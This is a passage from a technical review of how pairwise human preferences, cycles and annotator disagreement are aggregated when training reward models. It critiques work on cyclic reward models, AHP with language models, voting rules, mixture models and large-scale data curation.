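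The embeddings' lead over the Bradley–Terry model on Gemma-2B shrank from more than 5 points to about 1 when the HRC researchers repeated the comparison. The embeddings scored much the same both times, but the Bradley–Terry model scored 5 points higher the second time. On RewardBench 2 the embeddings had no consistent advantage. HRC beat the best alternative by 1.2 points on Gemma-2B and 0.9 on Llama-8B, and the paper reports no error bars for these figures. The paper emphasises questions with several equally correct answers, but the percentages it reports for them are all consistent with a set of 102 questions. If that is the size of the set, HRC led the best alternative by a single question on each network.

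These benchmarks test whether a model can separate right answers from wrong ones. A single score per answer could in principle do that perfectly, so representing cycles can't directly improve a model's results. If cyclic terms help, they must do so indirectly, perhaps by fitting inconsistent training labels that would otherwise distort the scores.

Flexible models can also beat Bradley–Terry on preferences that contain no cycles. Suppose people prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time and B to C 99% of the time. These preferences are transitive, with A on top, but very inconsistent. With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley–Terry ranks the responses by total wins and puts B first, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Embeddings can fit all three percentages. An advantage over Bradley–Terry is therefore at most evidence that preferences are inconsistent,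 not that they contain cycles.

Other design choices matter about as much as the cyclic term. HRC includes a gate that adjusts the strength of the cyclic term to each prompt. Replacing the gate with a constant lowered the score by 1.1 points on Gemma-2B, nearly all of HRC's lead. With four-number embeddings on Llama-8B, removing the gate raised the average by 0.4 points, and removing the limit on the embeddings' length raised it by 0.6, to the highest Llama score in the paper.

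Network size offers another clue about why HRC outperforms Bradley–Terry. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One arises because the network fails to distinguish responses that people treat differently, and a richer network reduces it. The other arises because no single score can fit cyclic preferences, and it tends to grow as the network distinguishes more responses and so exposes more cycles. In tests on people's preferences for jokes and sushi, the total was often lowest for representations of intermediate size. The paper studies cycles that come from pooling annotators, but its argument applies to any cycle. If HRC's advantage came from cycles, a larger network shouldn't remove it. On RewardBench 2, however, its lead was 1.7 points with Gemma-2B and 0.9 with Llama-8B. This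 suggests that the advantage comes from extra flexibility, although two networks from different developers are a small sample.

The results are no clearer when these models guide the training of a language model. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* compared its embeddings with Bradley–Terry in 12 settings on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. In all 12, the embeddings led to a higher win rate but also to longer responses, averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969 in one case. After a correction for length, their win rate was lower than Bradley–Terry's in 10 of the 12.

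HRC did better on the same benchmark. After three rounds of training, its full method reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.8% with Gemma-2B as the preference model, compared with 40.1% for Bradley–Terry. With Llama-8B the lead was smaller, 41.9% to 40.6%. However, these results seem to depend mostly on the score part of the model. In round t, the method multiplies the score part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic part has a weight of zero in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. With Gemma-2B, HRC was already 3 points ahead after the first round, when the language model received no reward for cyclic preferences. In a test with Llama-8B, the final win rate was 41.9% when early rounds emphasised the scores, 40.6% with equal weights and 38.7% when early rounds emphasised the cyclic part.

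A fair test would compare HRC with a model that replaces the cyclic term with a second score, multiplied by the same kind of gate. That model could adapt to each prompt almost as freely but could not represent a cycle. If HRC still performed better, and by a larger margin on triads that people had judged cyclic, the cyclic term would explain the advantage.

### Comparing one attribute at a time

Decision analysts also accept that people weigh several attributes, but they ask for comparisons on one attribute at a time and combine the answers with explicit weights, as in AHP. If the ratings of A, B and C represent ratios, the best response on each attribute scores 1/2, the next 1/3 and the last 1/6. With weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for clarity and 0.2 for brevity, the totals are 0.37 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.28 for C. Swapping the weights for accuracy and clarity puts B first with 0.38.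 Any fixed weights produce a transitive ranking, so the analyst can resolve an apparent contradiction by asking directly how important each attribute is.

Collecting comparisons on each attribute separately can help explain a cycle. If someone's comparisons on accuracy alone are cyclic, they probably contain a mistake. If the comparisons on each attribute are transitive but the overall choices form a cycle, the cycle comes from how the person combines the attributes.

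Collecting the extra information for ten responses and three attributes takes 135 comparisons instead of 45, plus three more for the weights. Fixed weights may also misrepresent people who do count attributes, or who care about brevity only when both responses are accurate. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* mentions reward models that score several attributes separately, and notes that they usually need annotations for each one.

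### AHP with language models

Recent systems use language models as the panel in AHP. Like He and colleagues' judge models, these systems mostly evaluate texts or make decisions, and do not train reward models.

Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, tested the whole procedure on legal questions. The language model chose the criteria, compared them in pairs, calculated weights and then scored the possible answers. GPT-4o-mini answered 73.3% of the questions correctly without AHP, 78.3% with AHP instructions, and 81.7% when software divided the task among several automatically created agents. These percentages are consistent with a set of 60 questions, in which case the total gain would be five questions. Mistral and Llama 3 did worse with AHP instructions, so the procedure apparently helps only models that are good at following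 long procedures.

People also found the task hard. Pairs of law students produced 20 sets of criteria and weights, and Han and colleagues discarded 12 of them as invalid or inconsistent. These students had legal training and guidance from an expert in decision making, and annotators without either might do no better.

In *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) use a judgment matrix that contains no judgments. A small language model rates texts, such as product reviews, from 1 to 5 on each criterion. The program then measures how differently the ratings are distributed in helpful and unhelpful reviews, as a distance d between 0 and 1. A criterion with a larger distance is more important, and the matrix entry for criterion i over criterion j is

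a(i,j) = 1 + 8 × (d(i) − d(j)),

with the reciprocal in the opposite entry.

Bang and colleagues say that this construction ensures consistency, and report that the consistency ratio never exceeded 0.039 in 300 random samples. The matrix is transitive but not quite consistent. For example, distances of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 give a ratio of 2.6 for each neighbouring pair. Those two ratios imply 6.76 for the remaining pair, but the formula gives 4.2. The formula also limits the size of this mismatch. With three criteria, the worst case is distances of 1, 0.5 and 0, where the direct ratio is 9 and the indirect ratio is 25. The consistency ratio is then 0.101, barely above Saaty's limit. Almost any data would pass, so a low ratio here results from the formula and is not evidence about anyone's preferences.

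### A test that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test whether cycles reflect real preferences by showing the same people the same triads again. If random error causes the cycles, a person who forms one will usually give a different pattern of answers the next time. Researchers cannot use the ChatGPT-history retest for this because it repeated separate pairs rather than whole triads.

Suppose someone has a transitive ranking and errs with probability e on each pair. Among the triads that were cyclic the first time, the expected share that form the same cycle again is

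e(1 − e) × (1 − 2e(1 − e)).

If someone has a fixed transitive ranking and makes random errors, a cycle in their answers would recur 11% of the time at the 20% error rate that matched the retest. If the error rate is the same for every pair, this figure cannot exceed 12.5%. It can reach 25% if the middle response is hard to tell from the other two but those two are easy to tell apart. Someone who draws a new transitive ranking before every question could repeat a cycle up to 30% of the time. A cycle that reflects real preferences would recur about half the time at a 20% error rate.

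Counting cycles is a much weaker test than checking whether they recur. If 5% of triads were real cycles and the rest transitive, the cycle rate would rise only from the noise baseline of 16% to 17.8%, while the share of cycles that recur would rise from 11% to 17%. Detecting that rise in recurrence reliably would take about 200 first-round cycles, or roughly 1,150 triads. Only the cyclic triads, and a sample of the others to measure the error rate, would need a second round. A third round on the cycles that had recurred would help separate the real ones from coincidences.

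The rounds should be far enough apart for people to forget their answers, with the responses in a new order. Tversky could repeat each pair 20 times because a gamble takes seconds to read, but annotators would soon recognise a long response. Someone who misses the same factual error every time would also repeat a cycle, so researchers should also ask annotators to compare the responses on each attribute. Recurring cycles would support the attribute explanation if those comparisons were transitive and predicted the direction of the cycle.

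## The view that inconsistency comes from pooling different people

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when no individual's preferences do. The three annotators whose votes formed a cycle each had a transitive ranking. If most cycles arise this way, deleting judgments to remove them discards honest answers, and a model with cyclic terms describes preferences that no individual has. The remedy is then to combine the judgments differently or to keep each person's judgments separate.

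### How often consistent people produce cycles

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves two results about cycles in majority preferences. The first is that, if no pair is tied, there are scores that put the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if there is no cycle. This is a weaker requirement than Bradley–Terry's, because the scores don't have to match the size of each majority.

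The second result is that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. It assumes at least three annotators, each of whom independently draws a strict ranking of all n responses. All rankings may be equally likely, or they may follow a Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator then picks the first place with probability proportional to the weights, picks the second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

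1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

The limit concerns the number of responses, not the number of people. Adding responses creates more triads but doesn't make any given triad more likely to be cyclic. If three annotators each draw a ranking uniformly at random, that probability is 12/216, or 5.6%. Ten responses contain 120 triads, so we would expect six or seven cycles. Liu and colleagues get a similar figure of about 6% for three responses when they draw the population shares of the six possible rankings at random.

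The Luce assumption also makes the result less damaging to reward models than it sounds. Under a Luce model, the share of people who rank response i above response j is λ(i)/(λ(i) + λ(j)), where λ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores of ln λ, so the whole population is perfectly consistent, and the cycles come from asking a small sample of it. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, three annotators form a cycle 2.5% of the time, while 101 annotators almost never would. Cycles persist in a large group only if it contains factions like Condorcet's three, and the theorem doesn't show how common those are.

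### Bradley–Terry as a voting rule

When every pair of responses gets the same number of votes, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by total wins. It therefore gives the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that adds up each option's share of the votes against each rival. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, credit this result to *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO also follows the Borda count.

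The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A:

| Pair | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 3 to 2 | A |
| A or C | 3 to 2 | A |
| B or C | 5 to 0 | B |

A beats both rivals and is the first choice of three people in five. But B has seven votes in total, while A has six and C has two. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks B first, 0.31 points ahead of A. The fitted scores imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A to B. With β at 0.1, a language model trained to the optimum on these scores would multiply the odds of B against A by about 21.

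Some people would defend that outcome because two annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) sets out two conditions we might expect a reward model to meet. Pareto optimality requires the model to score one response above another if everyone prefers the first. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to match the majority's preference on every pair whenever some ranking can do so. In the example, Bradley–Terry meets only the first condition.

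Xiao and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry respects majorities when exactly one annotator judges each pair. Every vote share is then 0 or 1, and a response that beats all the others has the most wins. They argue that using one annotator per pair is normal practice, because a second opinion on every pair would double the cost, and they offer their result as an explanation for RLHF's success.

However, the majority in this theorem is one person. If a developer sends each pair in the example to one of the five annotators at random, the fit always respects the recorded votes, but A, the crowd's favourite, beats both rivals only 36% of the time. B beats both 40% of the time, and the votes form a cycle the other 24%. Xiao and colleagues also cite a procedure in which a labeler ranks four to nine responses to a prompt. If one person ranks them all, the comparisons for that prompt reflect only that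 person's tastes, and different people's tastes mix only when the network learns from many prompts together.

For pairs with several votes, they propose replacing the votes with a single win for the option the majority preferred before fitting the scores. This turns Bradley–Terry into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of rivals they beat. A then has two wins, B one and C none. Given complete rankings from every annotator, the method satisfies both conditions, but it treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. It also leaves the original three annotators' cycle as a three-way tie.

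Nash learning, which looks for the language model that does best against its strongest rival, would also choose A every time in the five-person example. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the Nash solution is a single response if and only if a majority prefers that response to each of the others. A 51% majority for one response over each of the others is therefore enough to exclude everyone else's favourite, although Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a language model should instead reflect the split, so that if people divide 60% to 40% between two responses, it gives them in those proportions. Ordinary RLHF does this when β is 1 and the reference model gives the two responses equal probability. When β is 0.1, the response that 60% prefer appears 98% of the time.

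### Linear rewards that respect majorities

A linear reward multiplies a fixed list of features of each response by trained weights and adds up the results. The features limit which rankings it can produce. For instance, if there is only one feature and three responses have values of 0, 1 and 2 on it, no linear reward can put the middle one first.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, summarise earlier proofs that a linear reward trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can violate both conditions. It may score b above a even when everyone prefers a. According to their summary, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that more flexible rewards, built from polynomials of limited degree, fail too. Spreading the comparisons evenly over all directions in the feature space restores Pareto optimality, but the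 reward can still contradict majority preferences.

Nasipuri and colleagues write the two conditions into a linear programme. If the majority preferences contain cycles, the programme first removes enough preferences to break every cycle, while keeping all the unanimous ones. It then adds a small correction to each response's linear reward so that the corrected scores satisfy all the remaining preferences. These corrections exist only for responses in the training data, so the developer keeps only the linear reward. The programme therefore also penalises the linear reward for each comparison it would get wrong without the corrections.

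They tested it on data in which five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for deliberation. Each trial used 500 topics, or 2,000 statements. The table shows the percentage of preferences that the linear part reversed.

| Method | All preferences | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.5% | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Smallest corrections only | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
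| With penalty for wrong comparisons | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The reduction is large, but the researchers counted violations on the same preferences they had used to fit the rewards, and they left out the preferences that the program removed to break cycles. With 768 features and at most 3,000 pairs, the method could easily overfit. A developer would need the same comparison on new topics before preferring it to Bradley–Terry.

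### Averaging strengths instead of votes

When the three annotators gave consistent ratios, as an AHP panel would, the geometric mean turned their cycle into a tie. The geometric mean is consistent for any panel whose members are individually consistent. It averages log-odds, so the group's cycle sum is the average of its members' cycle sums, which are all zero. Inconsistent members' errors can also cancel out if they are in opposite directions.

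Averaging probabilities doesn't have this property. The three annotators' ratios for A over B were 2, 1/4 and 2, or probabilities of 0.67, 0.2 and 0.67, which average 0.51. The averages for B over C and C over A are also 0.51, so the pooled preferences form a slight cycle. The cycle grows as the annotators' preferences become stronger.

| Odds between neighbours in each ranking | Cycle sum with averaged probabilities | Cycle sum with geometric mean |
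|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 1.27 | 0 |
| Always prefers the higher one | 2.08 | Undefined |

Counting votes corresponds to the last row. A definite win has infinite odds, so a developer who has only yes-or-no labels cannot take the geometric mean.

Leaving out how strongly people prefer an option can change the result as well as the consistency. Suppose three people each benefit 1 point more from A than from B, and two each benefit 4 points more from B. The votes favour A, but the average benefit favours B by 1 point. If the two had preferred B by only 1 point, the votes would have been the same, but the average would have favoured A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* explains that this is why nobody can learn the average reward of a mixed population from anonymous choices.

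Asking annotators for preference strengths gives more influence to those who use extreme numbers, and one person's "three times as good" may be another's "slightly better". If three annotators rate A twice as good as B and a fourth rates B nine times as good as A, the product of the ratios is 8/9, so B wins. A developer could limit that influence by taking the median ratio, but in the three-annotator triad the medians are 2, 2 and 2, which restores the full cycle. Rescaling everyone's answers to the same spread removes exaggeration, but also any real difference in how much people care. In the five-person example, giving every step in every ranking the same strength puts B first again, as the Borda count does.

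The guarantee also requires the same people to judge every pair, with the same weight each time. Suppose the first annotator compares only A with B, the second only B with C, and the third only C with A. If each gives a ratio of 2 in favour of the first response named, the cycle sum is again 2.08, although all three people are consistent. Preference data are usually closer to this example than to an AHP panel, because different annotators judge different pairs.

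A developer with many answers from each annotator could fit a separate set of scores for each person, then average them. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean, and it works even if different people have judged different pairs. But Bradley–Terry scores measure how reliably someone makes the same choice, not how much the choice matters to them. An annotator who always prefers the shorter response but doesn't care much about length would have large score gaps, and so a large influence on the average.

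### Weighting experts and holding consensus rounds

Analysts who work with a small panel can also ask its members to move closer together. Herrera-Viedma, Alonso and colleagues (2007), in *A Consensus Model for Group Decision Making with Incomplete Fuzzy Preference Relations*, automate the work of the moderator who would normally lead this process. Experts give preference degrees, and the program fills any gaps with the additive rule. It then works in rounds:

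1. It measures how consistent each expert is and how closely the experts agree with each other.
2. It combines their answers into a group degree for each pair, with weights that depend on consistency and agreement.
3. If the overall level of consistency and agreement is too low, it tells the experts furthest from the group which answers to change, and to what value.

In their worked example, four experts compare four options. Average consistency is 0.97 and agreement is 0.76. The overall level is a weighted average of the two, with 75% of the weight on agreement. It comes to 0.81, just below the chosen threshold of 0.85.

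The weights in the second step are less sensible than the idea behind them. The program ranks the experts separately for each pair, again with 75% of the emphasis on agreement, so an expert's influence depends mostly on how closely they agree with the others. It then applies a rule meant to capture "most of" the experts, which ignores the first 30% and the last 20% of the ranking. With four experts, the top-ranked one gets no weight. When the first option is compared with the second, expert 4 is ranked top and the others get about 43%, 49% and 8%. FGD-Align's weights similarly favour the middle of the panel.

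It is also easiest to be consistent when making few comparisons. Expert 1 filled in only three of the 12 entries, all comparing the first option with the others. Those answers form no closed loop, so they cannot contradict each other, and the program gives this expert a perfect consistency of 1. Expert 4 filled in 11 entries and scored 0.97. Weighting annotators by consistency could also skew a reward model's data because the less consistent annotators in the PluriHarms data gave systematically lower harm ratings.

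Expert 4 is the only one whom the program asks to change existing answers. The new value is 25% of what the expert's other answers imply plus 75% of the group's degree. For the second option over the fourth, this gives

0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.78 ≈ 0.64,

where the expert had answered 0.20. The program also advises changing 0.40 to 0.69, 0.70 to 0.39 and 0.70 to 0.48. All four changes reverse the expert's preference. Expert 3 was less consistent, at 0.91, but was closer to the group and received no such advice.

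Herrera-Viedma and colleagues assume that everyone complies. Agreement then rises to 0.88, and the process ends because the overall level has passed the threshold. But consistency falls to 0.91, and expert 4's new table contradicts itself, with a degree of 0.69 for preferring the second option to the third and 0.60 for preferring the third to the second. The researchers acknowledge that the process works only if experts follow the advice. Their example contains no real people, so it provides no evidence that experts would do so or that the result would be a better decision.

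Consensus rounds can go badly wrong with yes-or-no answers, as the three annotators show. Each of them is in the minority on exactly one pair. The first is alone in preferring A to C, the second in preferring B to A, and the third in preferring C to B. If a moderator asks each person to reconsider that one answer and all of them give way, all three will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that none of them held at the start.

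Asking an outlier to reconsider is reasonable when the outlier may have missed something, such as a factual error in a response. A hospital also has to choose one supplier, and its managers may accept a decision more readily after discussing it. But this method's advice gives experts numbers without reasons, so they learn only that others disagree. On questions of taste or values, changing an answer because others disagree hides the disagreement without resolving it. If a reward model were trained on the revised answers, the minority's view would be missing from its training data.

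Most developers could not hold such consensus rounds, because few annotators see each pair and many have left the project by the time anyone analyses their answers. A developer can still exclude annotators who often disagree with the majority. This puts the same pressure on annotators in the minority as a consensus round does, but gives them no chance to defend their answers.

### Keeping different preferences apart

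Mixture models treat pooled choices as coming from several groups, each with its own consistent ranking. In Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, each comparison first picks group k with probability π(k), then follows that group's scores:

P(i over j in group k) = α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(−(r(i,k) − r(j,k)))).

Here α(k) is the share of choices that the group makes at random. Three groups of equal size, each with one of the three annotators' rankings, can reproduce the annotators' cycle as closely as we like.

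In the paper, Chawla and colleagues mainly study language models. They had seven models repeatedly compare 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. Before fitting the mixture, they tested whether a single ranking with independent noise could explain the choices. Under such a ranking, if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The models violated this condition more than chance would allow in nearly all cases, even when the researchers kept the prompt wording and item order fixed.

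To test whether the extra groups helped, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on those pairs. The mixture usually matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

They also fitted the mixture to existing human data on the car dilemmas. One ranking, which protects children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of comparisons. A second, which protects doctors and executives over children and pregnant women, accounted for 26%, and a third for 15%. A single average would hide this split. However, these percentages are shares of comparisons, so they don't show that 26% of participants consistently favoured executives.

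The results on factual tasks suggest more caution about what the groups represent. Cities have one correct order by population, yet it took several rankings to fit the answers of four of the seven language models. Denver, the 19th largest US city, was 41st in DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking but third in two others, which together had 41% of the weight. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish multiple rankings from errors that are correlated across items, and they have no independent check on the groups. When a mixture predicts better than one ranking, its groups may therefore reflect either different values or just different mistakes.

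### Why pairs alone don't identify the groups

Quite different populations can produce the same pairwise votes. Consider two crowds:

- Half of the first crowd ranks the responses A, B, C, and the other half C, B, A.
- Half of the second crowd ranks them B, A, C, and the other half C, A, B.

Both crowds split evenly on every pair. Everyone in the first crowd ranks B second, while everyone in the second ranks it first or last. A third crowd that voted by tossing coins would also split evenly.

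Three responses can be ranked in six ways. The shares of people who hold each ranking add up to 1, so there are five unknowns, but the pairwise votes provide only three numbers. With ten responses, there are 45 vote shares and more than 3.6 million possible rankings. Raheja and Pochhi report a formal result that pairwise preferences cannot identify the mix of annotators, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models can still return a definite answer, but only because it assumes that each group's choices follow a particular formula.

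Offering a third answer, such as "about the same", would identify a crowd whose members are indifferent and choose at random, but it would not distinguish the other two crowds, whose members all have strict preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether split votes reflect lasting differences between people or indifference hidden by a forced choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work in which Chidambaram and colleagues argue for three-way answers when training with DPO.

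The same review describes methods that use expectation–maximisation. They estimate how likely each annotator is to belong to each group, use those probabilities to train a separate language model for each group, and repeat both steps until the estimates settle. This is most useful if the developer can offer different models to different users. A developer who needs a single model must still decide how much each group should count.

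These methods require a record of which answers came from the same person. If one annotator compares A with B, B with C and A with C, the answers either give that person's ranking or show that their preferences are cyclic. Neither can be learned when three different people make one comparison each. A developer can therefore learn much more about the source of a cycle from the same number of judgments by giving all three comparisons to the same annotator and recording who gave each answer.

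## The view that a large reward model makes these techniques unnecessary

Consistency indices, completion and cycle repair mostly work on the responses to one prompt at a time, whereas a neural reward model scores every response with the same parameters. On this view, a developer with a large network and enough comparisons can skip those techniques, because what the model learns from one prompt fills the gaps on others and annotators' mistakes cancel out.

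### What one comparison teaches about other prompts

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 prompts, each with two responses, only one of which cites a source. One annotator votes on each pair, and 70% of the votes go to the response with the source. These data can't give usable scores for each prompt separately, because the estimated Bradley–Terry gap from a single vote is infinite. But a reward model that can recognise sources can use all 10,000 votes to estimate one number, the value of citing a source. The best estimate is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, with a standard error of about 0.02. This estimate also applies to prompts that no annotator has seen.

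Random mistakes do limited harm here. If annotators clicked the wrong response 20% of the time, the share of votes for the sourced response would fall from 70% to 62%, and the estimate from 0.85 to 0.49. The model would still score the sourced response higher, but by too small a margin. Cycles that arise by chance also tend to cancel, since they run in different directions on different prompts.

Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. If annotators overrate long responses, more data only makes the reward model reproduce that bias more reliably.

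### More responses than comparisons

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, try to explain why the Bradley–Terry model works on such sparse data. They contrast reward modelling with a chatbot leaderboard that had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 language models, or more than 26,000 per model. Preference data often contain only N/2 comparisons for N responses, because each response appears in a single pair. Estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N ln N comparisons. For 80,000 responses, that means about 900,000 comparisons, but the data would contain only 40,000. The comparison graph would consist of 40,000 unconnected pairs, so completion could not link them either.

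A reward model avoids this problem by learning a function that maps an embedding of the prompt and response to a score. Statisticians had used the same idea since the 1970s to predict the strength of new sports teams from facts such as their line-up. Sun and colleagues prove that, as the number of comparisons grows, a neural network of suitable size predicts people's choices ever more accurately, and its scores approach the true ones up to a constant.

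The proof assumes that every response has one true score, which depends smoothly on an embedding fixed in advance. It also assumes that each annotator sees the true score plus a personal bias, and that the differences between biases follow the distribution that produces Bradley–Terry probabilities. These assumptions rule out inconsistency such as the cycle in the three annotators' votes, since no true scores could produce a two-thirds majority on all three pairs. The theorem therefore covers missing comparisons but not contradictory ones.

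Its guarantee is also weak for large embeddings. If the true score never changes abruptly and lopsided pairs are rare, the bound on the error shrinks roughly as

n^(−2/(2 + d)),

where n is the number of comparisons and d is the length of the embedding. With d = 10, halving the bound takes 64 times as many comparisons. With d = 768, it takes 2^385 times as many, a number with 116 digits. Real reward models learn much faster than that, probably because the scores depend on far fewer than 768 directions in the embedding, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

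### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model can be useful even if it gets the gaps between scores wrong. A developer who generates 500 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will keep the same response as long as the scores put the responses in the right order. If annotators are right more than half the time on every pair and there are enough labels, the order that agrees with the most labels is the true one.

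Ordinary RLHF uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order, so getting the order right isn't enough. With β at 0.1, a 0.5-point gap multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by 148. Doubling every score leaves the order unchanged but raises that factor to about 22,000.

The formal guarantee about order is weaker than the argument behind it. It holds only if the model matches more than 85% of the noisy labels, which no model could do on new labels if annotators err 20% of the time. Even if a model matched 99% of them, the guaranteed share of correctly ordered pairs would be at most 60%.

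Choosing the best response requires only the order of the scores, so a classifier can serve as a simpler alternative to Bradley–Terry. It looks at one response at a time and predicts whether that response won its comparison, and the log-odds of winning are used as the score. In a test of both methods, an existing reward model supplied the labels in place of human annotators, with enough added noise to make 5% to 38% of them wrong. With 40,000 comparisons, Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and the classifier did better when more were wrong.

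Comparing responses to different prompts improved the results further, particularly when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality. Wider gaps in quality are easier to judge, and in one of the paper's calculations, a tenfold increase in the variance of the scores raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 84%. In theory, though, very wide gaps are harder to estimate precisely, because the error grows with 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the more likely choice. That factor is 4 for an evenly matched pair and 101 for one that people decide the same way 99% of the time.

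These experiments used simulated annotators instead of people. A simulated annotator can compare a poem with an answer about tax by comparing two numbers, but a person may find the comparison meaningless. The simulated annotators also shared one set of scores and made independent errors, so their inconsistencies average out.

Later theory still assumes one true reward, but *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) bounds a more practical quantity, the regret, which is the true reward lost by following the reward model's choices. An inaccurate reward model has no regret if it still ranks the best response first. The paper derives a sharper bound for data with clear preferences. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, cites work on measuring the uncertainty of reward models when annotators' preferences differ.

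### Curating 40 million comparisons

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger practical test in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources, selected 26 million, and used them to train reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. At its release, the best model beat all other open reward models on seven benchmarks.

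In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons brought no improvement over a model trained on the small starting set, so the noise did not simply average out. The table shows average benchmark scores after eight rounds of data collection, before the larger automatic stage.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Uncurated | 72.2 |
| Filtered by judge models and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
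| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus rejected comparisons with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

One likely reason is that the errors were not independent. Language models wrote prompts or responses in more than 99% of the data, and judge models supplied many of the labels, so the same bias could recur millions of times. Liu and colleagues also noticed, but did not study closely, that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format.

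The first stage of their curation process repeats four steps:

1. Language models describe each comparison, including the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice is, and what a good response should do.
2. Annotators check some of the comparisons and give them "gold" labels.
3. A reward model, trained on labels from judge models, predicts the gold labels. For each gold comparison, the program fetches similar ones from the unchecked pool. It fetches eight if the prediction was wrong, and fewer the more confident a correct prediction was (only one at 90% confidence).
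4. Judge models label the fetched comparisons after seeing similar gold examples, and these labels join the training data for the next round.

The second stage automatically checks tens of millions of comparisons, using a second reward model trained only on the human-verified labels. A comparison passes if its label agrees with this second model and with either the judge models or the best reward model from the first stage.

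This check removes cycles even though the process uses no judgment matrix and does not search for triads. The second reward model gives each response a single score, so at least one of the three labels in a cycle must contradict its scores and fail the check.

In effect, this is deletion, as in the view that inconsistency is error, but the reward model can use what it has learned from other prompts to choose what to delete. Greedy deletion has no basis for choosing among the three preferences in a triad. Liu and colleagues write that the process corrects or down-weights contradictory comparisons, but the steps they describe only keep, drop or reverse comparisons, without reducing the weight of any in the loss.

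In the first stage, annotators also give priority to objective and uncontroversial comparisons, and discard any they cannot decide. Language models described about three quarters of the comparisons as objective and a similar share as uncontroversial, and Liu and colleagues expect most cycles to occur among the rest. Some of the apparent gain in consistency may therefore come from leaving out questions on which people disagree.

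Even so, the results show how much the data matter. On RewardBench 2, the best model trained on the 26 million comparisons scored 84.1%. In the HRC experiments, a Bradley–Terry model with a similar Llama-8B network scored 70.1%, and adding a cyclic term raised the score by only 0.9 points. Many of the benchmark questions have clear right answers, though, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models handle real disagreement.

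The results also don't show that the decision analysts' techniques are unnecessary. Liu and colleagues compared their process with filtering that used no human guidance, but not with deleting the judgments that cause cycles. Their annotation took about nine months. The quality of the human work mattered too. In one test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score by 0.4 points, while those with guidelines, search engines and language models raised it by 3.2.

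### What the agreement figures measure

Liu and colleagues also had different combinations of people and language models label the gold comparisons again.

| Method | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Judge models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Judge models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

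Each percentage is the share of comparisons on which the new label matched the original gold label, which is not the same as accuracy against a known answer. The paper presents the figures as evidence of improved consistency, but they don't measure consistency in the decision analysts' sense, because a method could match 93% of the labels and still produce cycles among the other 7%.

The comparison with people also favours the hybrid. The original annotators could use language models, so people working without them had to reproduce labels made with better tools. The hybrid saw gold labels for similar comparisons before it answered. On subjective questions, its 84% measures agreement with one team of fewer than 20 annotators, and another team might have preferred different responses.

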